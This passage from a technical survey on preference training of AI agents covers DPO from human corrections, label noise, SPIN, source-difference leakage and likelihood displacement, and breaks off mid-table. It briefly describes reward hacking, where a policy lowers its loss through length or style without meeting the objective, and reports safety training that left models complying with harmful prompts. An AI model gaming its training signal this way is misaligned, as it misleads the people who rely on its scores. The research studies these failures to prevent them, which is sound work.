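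*ChairNav* (2026), which trains a self-driving wheelchair, also applies the user's correction to observations from before the takeover. It constructs a path from each observation to the route the user took afterwards. One takeover then gives several DPO pairs, but the chosen paths are calculated rather than steered by a person. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) instead apply the correction to predicted future states. They assume that the robot would keep taking the same action for a number of steps, and that the person would keep making the same correction. Increasing the number of steps covers more of the dangerous states ahead, but makes it less likely that the correction still applies.

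Annotators who work from recordings, as for UI-TARS, can avoid some of these problems because they can see how the attempt ended before deciding where it went wrong. This matters for computer agents because their errors may not show immediately. For example, an agent that edits the wrong copy of a file might see nothing unusual until it tries to send the file.

For *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had annotators examine 300 failed computer tasks and mark when each error first became recognisable. Many errors became visible only after several steps, whereas existing training data, including human demonstrations, contained mostly errors that showed immediately. In a separate test of agents taking over after a mistake, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a successor to the model above, completed 39.6 per cent of tasks when it took over immediately and 23.3 per cent when it took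 over five steps later. UI-TARS's post-reflection pairs cover only the step right after the mistake, so they don't directly teach these later recoveries. To teach them, Bu and colleagues trained on model-generated recoveries with SFT, not DPO.

### Choosing and editing the actions of social agents

People can also supervise an agent at every step instead of waiting for it to fail. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated characters who plan and attend events, such as a coffee tasting. Each character has its own goal and knows only part of the arrangements. Before a character acts, speaks, plans or rates the importance of a memory, GPT-4o proposes three outputs. An annotator who sees the same information as the model then chooses one or writes a replacement.

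Eight software engineers spent four weeks annotating 30 events, producing 57,239 pairs. Choosing a proposal gives two pairs, and writing a replacement gives three. Based on the published counts, this works out to about 28,000 decisions. The annotators wrote their own output in 1,217 of them, or 4 per cent, with the highest rate for dialogue, at 12 per cent. GPT-4o therefore wrote most of the preferred outputs, and the annotators only judged them.

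The trainers then fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using SFT on the accepted outputs followed by DPO on the pairs. They tested the models on ten new events, with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2 scoring behaviour from 1 to 5. SFT raised the average score across the three models and five measures by 0.61, and DPO added another 0.06. DPO's largest gain was 0.21, for being in the right place, but it slightly lowered the score for timing.

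As in UI-TARS, SFT had already used the preferred side of each pair, so DPO mainly added the contrast with the rejected side. GPT-4o produced the rejected proposals, which may not resemble the smaller models' own mistakes, and this could be one reason for the small gain. DPO also used a learning rate a tenth of SFT's.

### Whom to ask and how much agreement to require

People who correct an agent must know the task better than it does in the states where it needs help. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people's corrections had lower estimated values than both their full demonstrations and the actions of a well-trained policy. These estimates may undervalue people's actions, because they came from a value function trained with that policy, which may have learned a different strategy from theirs. Some of the differences were in approach, such as grasping an object from the left or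 the right. If someone replaces a workable grasp from the left with one from the right, the correction gives the trainer a preference between two good actions.

The controls can also blur who produced the chosen action. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) models users who nudge a robot without taking over completely. The recorded action is

a = (1 − α) a_robot + α a_person

where α is the strength of the nudge. Suppose the robot wants to turn 10 degrees left, the user wants 10 degrees right, and α is 0.3. The recorded action is a turn of 4 degrees left, so the chosen side of the pair still goes the wrong way. The paper's remedy for a related problem, removing one user's influence later, is a log of who made each correction, when they made it and what the robot would have done. Such a log would also let a trainer spot weak nudges and find out whether one annotator's corrections differ from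 everyone else's.

Asking two people about each step can reveal errors. Gao, Sheng and colleagues used one annotator per step, so they could not measure agreement. Their annotators chose GPT-4o's favourite 39.6 per cent of the time for actions and 29.3 per cent for the importance of memories, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance. The annotators may have noticed things GPT-4o missed, or their choices may have been partly arbitrary, but we can't tell which without a second person's choices on the same steps.

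Suppose each annotator independently mislabels 20 per cent of pairs. Keeping only the pairs on which two annotators agree lowers the error rate to 6 per cent but discards 32 per cent of the data. A majority vote among three annotators keeps all the data, with an error rate of 10 per cent. For corrections, however, it makes more sense to require annotators to agree that the agent's action was wrong than to agree on its replacement, because one might click the star and another press the keyboard shortcut, and both would be right.

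### What wrong labels do to training

DPO can give wrong labels more influence as the policy improves, because it gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to their labels. Suppose a policy has learned from 100 similar pairs, 20 of them mislabelled, and now favours the better action by a margin of 2.2. The 80 correct pairs each have an update weight of 0.10, for a total of 8, while the 20 wrong pairs each have a weight of 0.90, for a total of 18. Further training therefore reduces the margin to 1.39, where the two totals are equal. If the pairs are less alike, the model may instead memorise the wrong labels individually. Xiao and colleagues note that a separate reward model can smooth out such errors, whereas DPO tends to overfit to the pairs it receives.

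Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, propose a loss that allows the policy to disagree with some labels. RoDiF trains diffusion policies, and it obtains the log-ratio for a movement by adding up the log-ratios of the steps that remove the noise. Each pair then casts a vote vᵢ = σ(mᵢ), where mᵢ is its margin. The vote is close to 1 if the policy agrees with the label and close to 0 if it disagrees. Leaving out two scaling constants, the loss for N pairs is

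loss = −log σ(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N − (1 − γ)N)

The setting γ is the largest share of labels that the trainer expects to be wrong. If γ is 0.3, the loss becomes small once the votes add up to more than 70 per cent of N, so training does little to make the policy fit the remaining labels.

The loss also changes each pair's weight to vᵢ(1 − vᵢ), apart from a factor common to all pairs. This weight is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.09 at a margin of 2.2 or −2.2. In the example, the 80 correct labels would now have four times the total weight of the 20 wrong ones. However, a correct label has little influence if the policy strongly disagrees with it.

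Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five simulated robot tasks in which several approaches work but the user prefers one, such as passing an obstacle on the left. They paired every trajectory that followed the preferred approach with every one that did not, then reversed the labels on a random share of the pairs. The table shows how often the policy used the preferred approach.

| Task | Before training | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
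|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

With correct labels, RoDiF and ordinary DPO performed about equally well, but DPO's performance fell more as the share of wrong labels grew. On the obstacle task with 20 per cent wrong labels, IPO reached 47 per cent and CPO, another variant of DPO, reached 70 per cent. Small differences are weak evidence, since the block-pushing policy did better with 20 per cent wrong labels than with none.

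For the obstacle and pushing tasks, Vatsa and colleagues set γ using the true error rate, which a trainer working with real annotators would not know. They used 0.3 when 20 per cent of labels were wrong and 0.4 when 30 per cent were. For the other three tasks, they kept γ at 0.45. Setting γ too low forces the policy to fit wrong labels. If γ is very high, the loss barely changes the policy. Every vote starts at 0.5, so with γ at 0.8 the votes exceed the required 20 per cent before training begins. A value of 0.8 did not work well in the experiments.

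Random reversals are also easier to overcome than many human errors. Each trajectory appeared in many pairs, so most of its labels were still correct and contradicted the wrong ones. In a set of corrections, a particular mistake may appear only once, with no other label to contradict it. If annotators consistently replace a working keyboard shortcut with a click on the star, their labels agree with one another. The policy can fit these labels along with the correct ones, so RoDiF has no basis for ignoring them.

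## Checking that the pairs compare quality and not authorship

Marking the human side as chosen in every pair can build a consistent error into the labels, because any difference between human and model data also becomes a difference between chosen and rejected. Some of these differences reflect quality, such as clicking the star instead of the heart. Others are *source differences*, which occur consistently but have nothing to do with quality, such as differences in format, length or style.

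DPO's loss treats both kinds of difference alike, and a difference in source can be easier to exploit. Suppose annotators write about 12 tokens of reasoning before each click and the model writes 45. Suppose also that training lowers the log-probability of each of the model's 45 tokens by 0.5 and changes nothing else. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 45 × 0.5 = 2.25, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.100. In the earlier example, making the star more likely than the heart lowered the loss only to 0.616. Training could bring the loss close to zero by changing how the agent writes, while the agent still clicks the heart. Xiao and colleagues classify such use of length and style as reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without meeting the actual objective.

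### Where SPIN's training should stop

SPIN builds such pairs deliberately, and Chen and colleagues argue that its training ends in the right place. They describe each round as a game between two versions of one model. The newer version learns to tell the dataset's outputs from those of the older version. It then becomes the opponent in the next round. The loss for each pair is DPO's. The dataset supplies the chosen action, and π_t, the model at the start of round t, supplies the rejected one and serves as the reference. (The paper also allows other losses that are convex and fall as the margin grows.)

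Suppose people click the star 70 per cent of the time and use the keyboard shortcut 30 per cent of the time, and the model has learned to do the same. A pair then has the star chosen and the shortcut rejected with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the reverse with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The two kinds of pair are equally likely, so their effects cancel and the model doesn't change. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss is at its minimum when the model's distribution matches the dataset's. They also prove that if the distributions differ, there is some value of β for which the model is not yet at the minimum.

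The proof assumes that the network can represent people's distribution exactly, and it uses averages over unlimited data. A real dataset often has only one recording per state. If that recording shows the star, the matched model still produces the shortcut in 30 per cent of its samples. Each of those samples forms a pair with the shortcut as the rejected action, and no reverse pair offsets its effect on training.

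The value of β also matters. If every round reaches its exact minimum, the new policy is proportional to

π_t(a | s) × [p(a | s) / π_t(a | s)]^(1/β)

where p is people's distribution. The table applies this formula to the odds of the star against the shortcut. The model starts with even odds, and people's odds are 2.33.

| β | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.53 | 1.89 |
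| 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.44 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4,784 | almost 0 |

When β is above 0.5, the model's odds approach people's odds, and when β is 1, they match after one round. At 0.5 the model's odds alternate above and below people's odds forever, and below 0.5 the overshoot grows each round. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger β as the model nears its target, and real training stops well short of each minimum, which limits the overshoot. Still, the proof shows only that training would leave a matching policy unchanged, not that it will produce one.

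To match the dataset's answers, the model would also have to copy their wording, length and habits. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how most commuters travel in Southampton. The dataset's answer opens with a disclaimer about having no current data and then names buses. The model at first invented percentages, such as 55 per cent for cars. After one round of training, it gave no figures and also began with a disclaimer about lacking the latest data. Dropping the invented figures is an improvement. The new opening may be honest caution or a copied phrase, and the loss rewards it in either case.

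### What happens over several rounds

SPIN's average score rose by 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, and the gains then shrank towards zero. Similarly, in *FormulaSPIN* (2026), the share of spreadsheet formulas that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 70.1 to 74.9 per cent over the first four rounds and then levelled off.

Performance also declined after the peak in other experiments. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, repeated SPIN on ten benchmarks. The average score rose from 38.56 to 41.14 by the third round, then fell to 40.62 by the fifth. *SPACE* (2025) also reports declines after the peak, for SPIN and for versions with two other preference losses.

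Wang, Sun and colleagues attribute the model's decline to the shrinking difference between its answers and the dataset's. If the two answers are identical, the loss is constant and every policy minimises it. But a constant loss has no gradient, so identical pairs leave the parameters unchanged and can't make the model worse. The decline is more likely to come from pairs that still differ, and late in training a growing share of those differences may be in wording.

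T-SPIN adds a second comparison, which trains the model to prefer its latest answer to the one it gave before any training. It also drops the reference policy. After five rounds, T-SPIN averaged 43.47, compared with 41.79 for a version without the second comparison. Both answers in that comparison come from versions of the same model, so they share many of its habits.

### Comparing two models instead of a model and a demonstrator

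Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, had already proposed leaving the demonstrator's outputs out of the pairs. They trained a classifier to tell good outputs from bad and used its score as a reward. They argue that if the good examples come from an outside expert and the bad ones from the model, the classifier may learn the expert's choice of verbs or response format, so that the reward mostly reflects who wrote an answer rather than how good it is.

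One remedy is to fine-tune the model on the demonstrations first, then use its outputs as the good examples and the original model's outputs as the bad ones. Experiments with this method used demonstrations from GPT-4, not people, and tested whether chat replies were harmless and helpful. Each reward model was used to choose one of several answers. The reward model trained on the fine-tuned and original models' outputs chose better answers than those trained with GPT-4's answers as the good examples, and it matched or beat one trained on ordinary preference data.

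Pairs that include the demonstrator were still useful. Sun and van der Schaar ran plain DPO with GPT-4's answers as chosen and the initial model's as rejected, and this beat DPO trained on the usual preference pairs in both tasks.

The remedy has two weaknesses. SFT teaches the model the demonstrator's style as well as the task, so some of the difference between the sources remains in the new pairs. The fine-tuned model can also be wrong. In the bookmark example, the agent still clicks the heart 60 per cent of the time after SFT, so 60 per cent of the chosen actions would be clicks on the heart.

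### The same pairs with different labels

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tested how much harm labelling by author does. They collected answers from two models, Gemma-2-9B and the weaker Mistral-7B, to 60,000 prompts. One version of the dataset always marked Gemma's answer as chosen. In the other, a reward model chose the better answer from each of the same pairs, and it chose Mistral's in about 30 per cent of them. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat GPT-4's, after correcting for length.

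| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Two authors, labelled by author | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| Two authors, labelled by reward model | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| The model's own answers, labelled by reward model | 22.4% | 22.8% |

Labelling the pairs by author turned a 6-point gain into a 4-point loss for the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Gemma's answers contained more emojis, and so did the trained model's. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, however, the smaller model did slightly better with author labels (14.9 against 13.6 per cent). On the first benchmark, each model did best when trained on pairs in which a single model had written both answers, so authorship could not reveal the label. Llama-2-7B did best with its own answers, and Llama-3.2-1B did best with Gemma's, at 24.6 per cent.

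### Ranking simulated drives by their distance from a human one

The most direct test with human demonstrations comes from traffic simulation. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, worked with a small model at Waymo, a self-driving car company, that had already learned to imitate recorded human drives. Given one second of real traffic, the model generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

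Their method uses the human drive to rank the model's attempts and never puts it in a pair:

1. The model generates 64 rollouts for each recorded scene.
2. Five features describe each road user at every time step: whether it has collided, its distance from the road boundary, its clearance from others, its control effort and its speed.
3. An optimal-transport calculation measures how far each rollout is from the human drive.
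4. The 16 nearest rollouts become the chosen sides and the 16 farthest the rejected sides, which gives 16 pairs per scene.
5. A version of contrastive preference learning, the regret-based method described earlier, trains the model on the pairs.

Optimal transport treats the features of each drive as a set of points, one for each time step, and moves one set onto the other with the smallest total weighted change in features. The weights are 10 for collisions, 5 for the road boundary, 2 for clearance, and 1 each for effort and speed. A car that brakes half a second late passes through nearly the same speeds and clearances as the human driver, so the calculated distance between the two drives stays small even if the car is some metres out of position. The calculation ignores the order of the time steps, so it would not detect a car doing the right things in the wrong sequence.

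For comparison, Tian and Goel built the same number of pairs with the human drive as the chosen trajectory and a rollout as the rejected one. "Realism" in the table measures how probable the real traffic is, given 32 of the trained model's rollouts.

| Training | Realism |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.721 |
| Human drive against rollout | 0.720 |
| Imitating the nearest rollouts | 0.723 |
| Nearest against farthest, ranked by position error | 0.714 |
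| Nearest against farthest, ranked by optimal transport | 0.739 |

Training on human-against-model pairs brought no gain. Imitating the nearest rollouts brought almost none, so the comparison with the farthest ones mattered. The model trained on ranked rollouts gave the nearer of two rollouts the higher likelihood 84 per cent of the time. The model trained on human-against-model pairs did so 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

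These measures favour the method, because its own distance determines which rollout counts as nearer and the realism score uses the same features. The position error of the best rollout is a more independent measure. It rose slightly, from 1.398 to 1.413, after training on the ranked rollouts, and much more, to 1.539, after training on pairs that set a human drive against a model rollout.

### Why the human drives taught so little

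The likelihoods during training suggest a reason. The model had already been trained to imitate the human drives, so it gave them a much higher probability than its own rollouts from the start. Training on human-against-model pairs raised the probability of the human drives further but barely changed that of the near and far rollouts. The margin between human drives and rollouts could therefore grow without affecting how the model chose between a good rollout and a bad one. Training on ranked rollouts made the near ones more probable and the far ones less probable. Training the model to imitate the near rollouts made both kinds more probable, presumably because they came from the same model and were similar.

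Tian and Goel also trained a separate classifier to tell human drives from rollouts. It was right 83 per cent of the time, but it relied heavily on smoothness. Real cars move smoothly because of physical constraints, whereas the model's trajectories can zigzag. The classifier gave 0.19 to a rollout that zigzagged but otherwise resembled human driving, and 0.88 to a smooth one in which vehicles got stuck on the road.

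Ranking by distance makes the criterion explicit, but someone still has to choose which features it uses. Realism reached 0.724 with collisions as the only feature, but was 0.710 with only progress and 0.705 with only comfort, both below the starting model.

The number of pairs also mattered. With an average of half a pair per scene, realism fell below the starting model's, and Tian and Goel suspect that the model over-optimised an incomplete signal. With more pairs, the same amount of drift from the reference policy gave better results. Automatic ranking made it practical to use more pairs, since they estimate that one person would need about 633 days to rank the pairs they used.

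For the bookmark agent, a similar method could compare each rollout's result with the person's, which was that the bookmark exists, the wish list is unchanged, and the page is still open. Clicking the star and using the shortcut would both be at distance zero from that result, so the trainer would not pair them. But if all 64 rollouts click the heart, SFT or a human correction has to supply the right action, as it does when a judge compares the model's own attempts.

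### When the person did worse

Differences that only show whether a person or the model produced a trajectory are not a valid reason to prefer the person's. Sometimes the person's trajectory shouldn't be preferred at all, because the person did the task no better than the model, or did it worse.

Sun and van der Schaar point out that SPIN assumes the model is always weaker than the demonstrations. In their harmlessness task, an existing reward model gave GPT-4's demonstrations an average of 1.704 and the SFT model 1.785, so the model was already better than the demonstrations by this measure. Over three rounds of SPIN, the model then scored 1.753, 1.747 and 1.769. The differences are small, and GPT-4 had refused some of the prompts, which may have lowered its score. But one would expect the model's score to fall when training keeps marking the weaker response as chosen. Chen and colleagues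 acknowledge that a fixed set of target data limits the model's performance.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and comparatively little on the quality of the rejected ones. A careless human trajectory on the chosen side therefore probably does more harm than a poorly selected model trajectory on the rejected side.

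Slow and careless trajectories look much alike in the data. Suppose a person opens the wrong menu, closes it and then clicks the star, while the model clicks the star at once. Both succeed, but a trainer who marks the person's trajectory as chosen because a person produced it teaches the agent to prefer the detour to the direct route. ETO's rule of discarding ties would remove this pair. If the number of steps matters, the trainer can instead keep the pair and mark the model's trajectory as chosen.

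Knowledge that the model lacks is harder to detect, because the human trajectory may be flawless. Suppose the browser offers two bookmark folders, "Work" and "Home". The person selects the one they want, but neither the instruction nor the screen shows which one that is, so the model asks. The trainer marks the person's choice as better, although asking was the best action given what the model knew. People recording their own tasks never need to ask, so asking is the rejected action in every such pair, and the agent learns to guess.

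More recordings do not solve this problem. If 60 per cent of people pick "Work" and 40 per cent pick "Home", the agent learns to guess "Work" more often, and asking the question is still the rejected action in every pair. The trainer has to add the missing information to the instruction or leave the step out of the pairs.

### A worked test for leaks

Before running DPO, a trainer can test for the most obvious source differences by training a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, on length and format alone. Given both trajectories in a pair, the classifier predicts which one is labelled as chosen. Its inputs might be the number of reasoning tokens, the number of steps, the coordinate format and whether there is a closing phrase. They should not include what the agent clicked.

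Suppose the trainer has 1,000 pairs, trains the classifier on 800 and tests it on the other 200, with no task in both groups. Guessing would get about 100 right, and between 86 and 114 in 95 per cent of such tests. The results might look like this:

| Test pairs | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|
| As collected | 184 |
| After putting both sides in the same format | 121 |
| Same format, only pairs in which the model also succeeded | 104 |

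In the first test, a classifier uses length and format to identify the chosen side 92 per cent of the time, which is a serious leak. The trainer then converts human clicks into the agent's action format and has one model write the reasoning text for both sides. Rendering each pair in several formats, as *Agentic-DPO* does, also helps. The classifier now gets 121 pairs right, which is still more than chance would explain.

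The remaining difference could be one of quality, because an agent that gets stuck produces longer trajectories. The third test checks this by retraining and testing the classifier only on pairs in which both sides succeeded. Failure can't explain a difference in length in these pairs, and the classifier does no better than guessing. If it had still scored 121, the trainer would have to look for another trait that identifies the author. The trainer should use these pairs only for the test, and not for DPO unless one side is better for some other reason.

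Passing this test is not enough. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to refuse harmful requests. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the model itself, a linear classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. The DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps, yet Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 56 per cent of harmful prompts. When the model wrote both responses and a reward model ranked them, it complied with 16 per cent. Scores on general tests hardly differed, so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

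They then tried to remove the leak from a similar dataset, which paired responses that people had preferred with the model's own. The attack success rate was 51 per cent before any change, 49 per cent after matching average lengths, 60 per cent after cleaning up the format and 53 per cent after matching relevance to the prompt. Some other difference between the responses still revealed their source. In the driving example, a test of length and format would also have missed the difference in smoothness.

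### Further checks on the pairs

A classifier that sees the full content can find less obvious traits, but a high score is harder to interpret, because good and bad actions should differ. Wang, Chen and colleagues found the safest models at moderate levels of separability. When the two sides were almost indistinguishable, the labels probably carried too little information about safety. Four further checks help to show whether the difference is one of quality:

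1. Train a classifier on full human and model trajectories, then let it rank the model's own rollouts on tasks with known results. If it ranks successes above failures no more often than chance, it has learned to recognise the author. Tian and Goel exposed the reliance on smoothness in much this way.
2. Score both sides with the same success test, and record steps and side effects. Discard the pair or swap its labels if the person did no better.
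3. Show a sample of pairs, in a common format, to someone who doesn't know which side is human. If this judge prefers the model's side in 30 of 100 pairs, labelling by author probably gets a similar share of the dataset wrong. Ask the judge also to mark steps that depend on information missing from the state.
4. Watch the first training steps. A loss that drops almost to zero at once suggests that the pairs contain an easy shortcut.

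If several candidate pairs exist for each task, the trainer can also select those with a large difference in quality and few other differences. Huang and Goyal score each pair with

DCRM = [σ(difference in reward) − 0.5] / (edit distance + difference in log-probability + 1)

The edit distance counts the token changes needed to turn one side into the other, and the reference policy supplies the log-probabilities. In the paper's chat experiments, a dataset's average score correlated at 0.59 with the improvement after training. A human trajectory that differs from the model's in every sentence scores low even if it is clearly better. A correction that replaces one click and leaves the rest of the text unchanged scores high, provided that the reward model gives the better click a higher reward.

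## Running the training without losing the human action

Even with well-checked pairs, DPO can make the person's action less likely. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities in the pair, so it can fall while both probabilities fall. In the three-action example, successful training left the star at 0.5, the heart at 0.3 and the shortcut at 0.2, with a loss of 0.62. Suppose training instead ends with the star at 0.1, the heart at 0.01 and the shortcut at 0.89. With β at 0.1, the margin is

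0.1 × [log(0.1/0.2) − log(0.01/0.6)] = 0.34

and the loss is 0.54. By the measure that training minimises, this is the better result. But the agent now clicks the star half as often as before training, and it nearly always takes an action that the pair does not contain.

This is likelihood displacement. It is harmless here because the shortcut also adds the bookmark, but the loss would be the same if the third action were clicking "Buy now".

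Displacement is more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot because an agent executes the action it samples, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. If the agent buys the wrong item, for example, the purchase goes through, and the agent then has to continue from a page that no demonstration covers.

### When the probability goes to the wrong action

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They produced both kinds in a very small experiment in which a model read a statement and said, in a single token, whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on one prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts.

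Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the tokens that gained probability were variants such as "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by multiplying that vector with another, computed from the text so far. Suppose each vector is a single number on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the number computed from the text in the direction (−1) − (−2) = +1, towards agreement. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but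 Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for them. The closer the vectors of the two tokens in the pair, the more probability the chosen token tends to lose. The tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

For longer outputs they derive a similarity score, CHES:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the internal vectors the model computes before each token of the chosen output, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected output. The score was tested by training models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in its range. The chosen outputs fell further in probability in sets with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits separating the two outputs did not predict how far the chosen output's probability fell.

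Pairs with a longer rejected output tend to have higher CHES scores, because the model's internal vectors nearly always have positive inner products. Pairing a short human trajectory with a long failed one is therefore also risky. Corrections that change one click and leave the reasoning untouched may score high as well, although they do well on Huang and Goyal's measure. Computing CHES takes only one pass of the model over the data, so a trainer can check the pairs before training.

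In their largest experiment, Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set, and marked refusals as preferable to compliance. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B, although the training was meant to teach only refusal. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the fall. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than adding the SFT term did.

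A similar case for an agent would be a pair of careful clicks, such as "Cancel" chosen over "Go back". Training on many such pairs could make "Confirm" more likely.

### Whether human actions are more exposed

People often take actions that the model rarely would. Research on a related problem, the *squeezing effect*, suggests that whether training loses such an action depends more on the rejected action than on how unlikely the human action was. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that lowering the probability of an already unlikely output concentrates probability on the model's most likely outputs and reduces it for the rest. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also traces the effect to "easy negatives" among the rejected outputs.

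When training begins, the model's own mistakes are likely under its policy, so rejecting them should barely lower the probability of other actions. As training succeeds, the mistakes become rare, and each further update against them lowers the probability of other actions more. These can include the human action if it is unlikely under the policy.

The safety experiment gives some evidence that training is not especially likely to lower the probability of unfamiliar chosen responses. Razin and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of responses that various other models had written and people had labelled. The chosen responses in these pairs became more likely, while those in the model's own pairs became less likely. The chosen and rejected responses were probably less alike in the other models' pairs, which would explain the difference. People wrote none of the responses, so the result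 applies to human actions only by analogy.

A human action can become much more likely and still be rare. Suppose the agent initially gives the star a probability of 0.001, the heart 0.6 and the shortcut 0.399. If each action has its own adjustable score, raising the odds of the star against the heart a hundredfold changes the probabilities to 0.02 for the star, 0.13 for the heart and 0.85 for the shortcut. The agent still clicks the star only about once in 50 attempts, and most of the probability the heart loses goes to the shortcut, which was already likely.

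### Five changes to the loss

Below, r̂⁺ and r̂⁻ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected actions.

**An SFT term.** The simplest remedy is to keep imitating the chosen action during preference training:

loss = DPO loss − α log π(a⁺ | s)

In the bookmark example, any α above about 0.05 makes the good outcome score better than the displaced one. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which describes a web research agent, adds this term to DPO on whole trajectories to keep training stable and behaviour consistent. Models produced both trajectories in each pair, and the chosen one was the one with the correct final answer.

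The SFT term does not shrink as the margin grows, and it does not depend on the reference policy. Cho, Oh and colleagues (*Rethinking DPO*, 2025) point out that with common settings (β at 0.1 and α at 1), the SFT term pushes the chosen output up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. When they trained a small model for 100 passes over a small dataset, the combined loss drove the chosen answers towards a probability of 100 per cent, far from the reference policy.

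**DPO-Positive.** This variant subtracts a penalty from the margin if the chosen action falls below its reference probability:

loss = −log σ(r̂⁺ − r̂⁻ − λ max(0, −r̂⁺))

DPO-Positive's penalty disappears once the chosen action is back at its starting probability, so the method does not require that probability to rise any further. Training can also offset the penalty by making the rejected action even less likely.

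**IPO.** As described earlier, IPO sets a finite target for the change in the log-odds of the pair:

loss = (log[π(a⁺ | s)/π_ref(a⁺ | s)] − log[π(a⁻ | s)/π_ref(a⁻ | s)] − 1/(2β))²

This limits how far apart the two probabilities move, but not whether they rise or fall. With β at 0.1, a policy that gives the star a probability of 0.1, the heart 0.002 and the shortcut 0.898 meets the target almost exactly. Razin and colleagues repeated their single-token experiment with IPO and again found displacement.

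**Bounded DPO.** Cho and colleagues replace the rejected action's probability with a mixture:

π_mix(a⁻ | s) = λ π(a⁻ | s) + (1 − λ) π_ref(a⁻ | s)

The rest of the loss is the same as in DPO. With λ at 0.5, the mixture can never fall below half the reference probability, so making the rejected action rarer soon does little to lower the loss. Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss on a single pair falls at every step, the chosen action keeps at least (1 − λ) times its reference probability, which is 0.1 for the star. The guarantee does not cover datasets with many pairs, where one pair's loss can rise while the average falls.

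**Normalised rewards.** Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, penalise any change in the two actions' combined probability:

penalty = λ (log{[π(a⁺ | s) + π(a⁻ | s)] / [π_ref(a⁺ | s) + π_ref(a⁻ | s)]})²

If the star and the heart must keep a total probability of 0.8, whatever the heart loses goes to the star. The probability of a long answer is tiny, so for outputs of several tokens Im and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. The penalty then no longer keeps the total of the actual probabilities fixed, so for most agents it is only an approximate safeguard.

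The table shows each loss for three possible outcomes of training. The settings are β = 0.1, α = 0.5 for the SFT term, and λ = 5 for DPO-Positive, 0.5 for Bounded DPO and 0.1 for normalised rewards. The table treats each action as a single token, and the shortcut has the remaining probability.

| Loss | Star 0.5, heart 0.3 | Star 0.2, heart 0.01 | Star 0.1, heart 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
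| DPO with SFT term | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| IPO | 11.5 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Bounded DPO | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Normalised rewards | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Only the SFT term, Bounded DPO and normalised rewards give the first outcome the lowest loss. DPO-Positive penalises the third outcome but gives the second the lowest loss, even though the star has gained nothing there and the agent uses the shortcut 79 per cent of the time.

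### How the remedies perform

Most of the experiments used chat models. Cho and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models and tested how well they followed instructions. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.3 with DPO, 26.0 with the SFT term added, 26.5 with DPO-Positive and 27.2 with Bounded DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.7, 73.5, 72.5 and 74.3, in the same order. They ran each configuration once, so differences of a point or less mean little.

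Im and colleagues compared answers with GPT-4's, correcting for length. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
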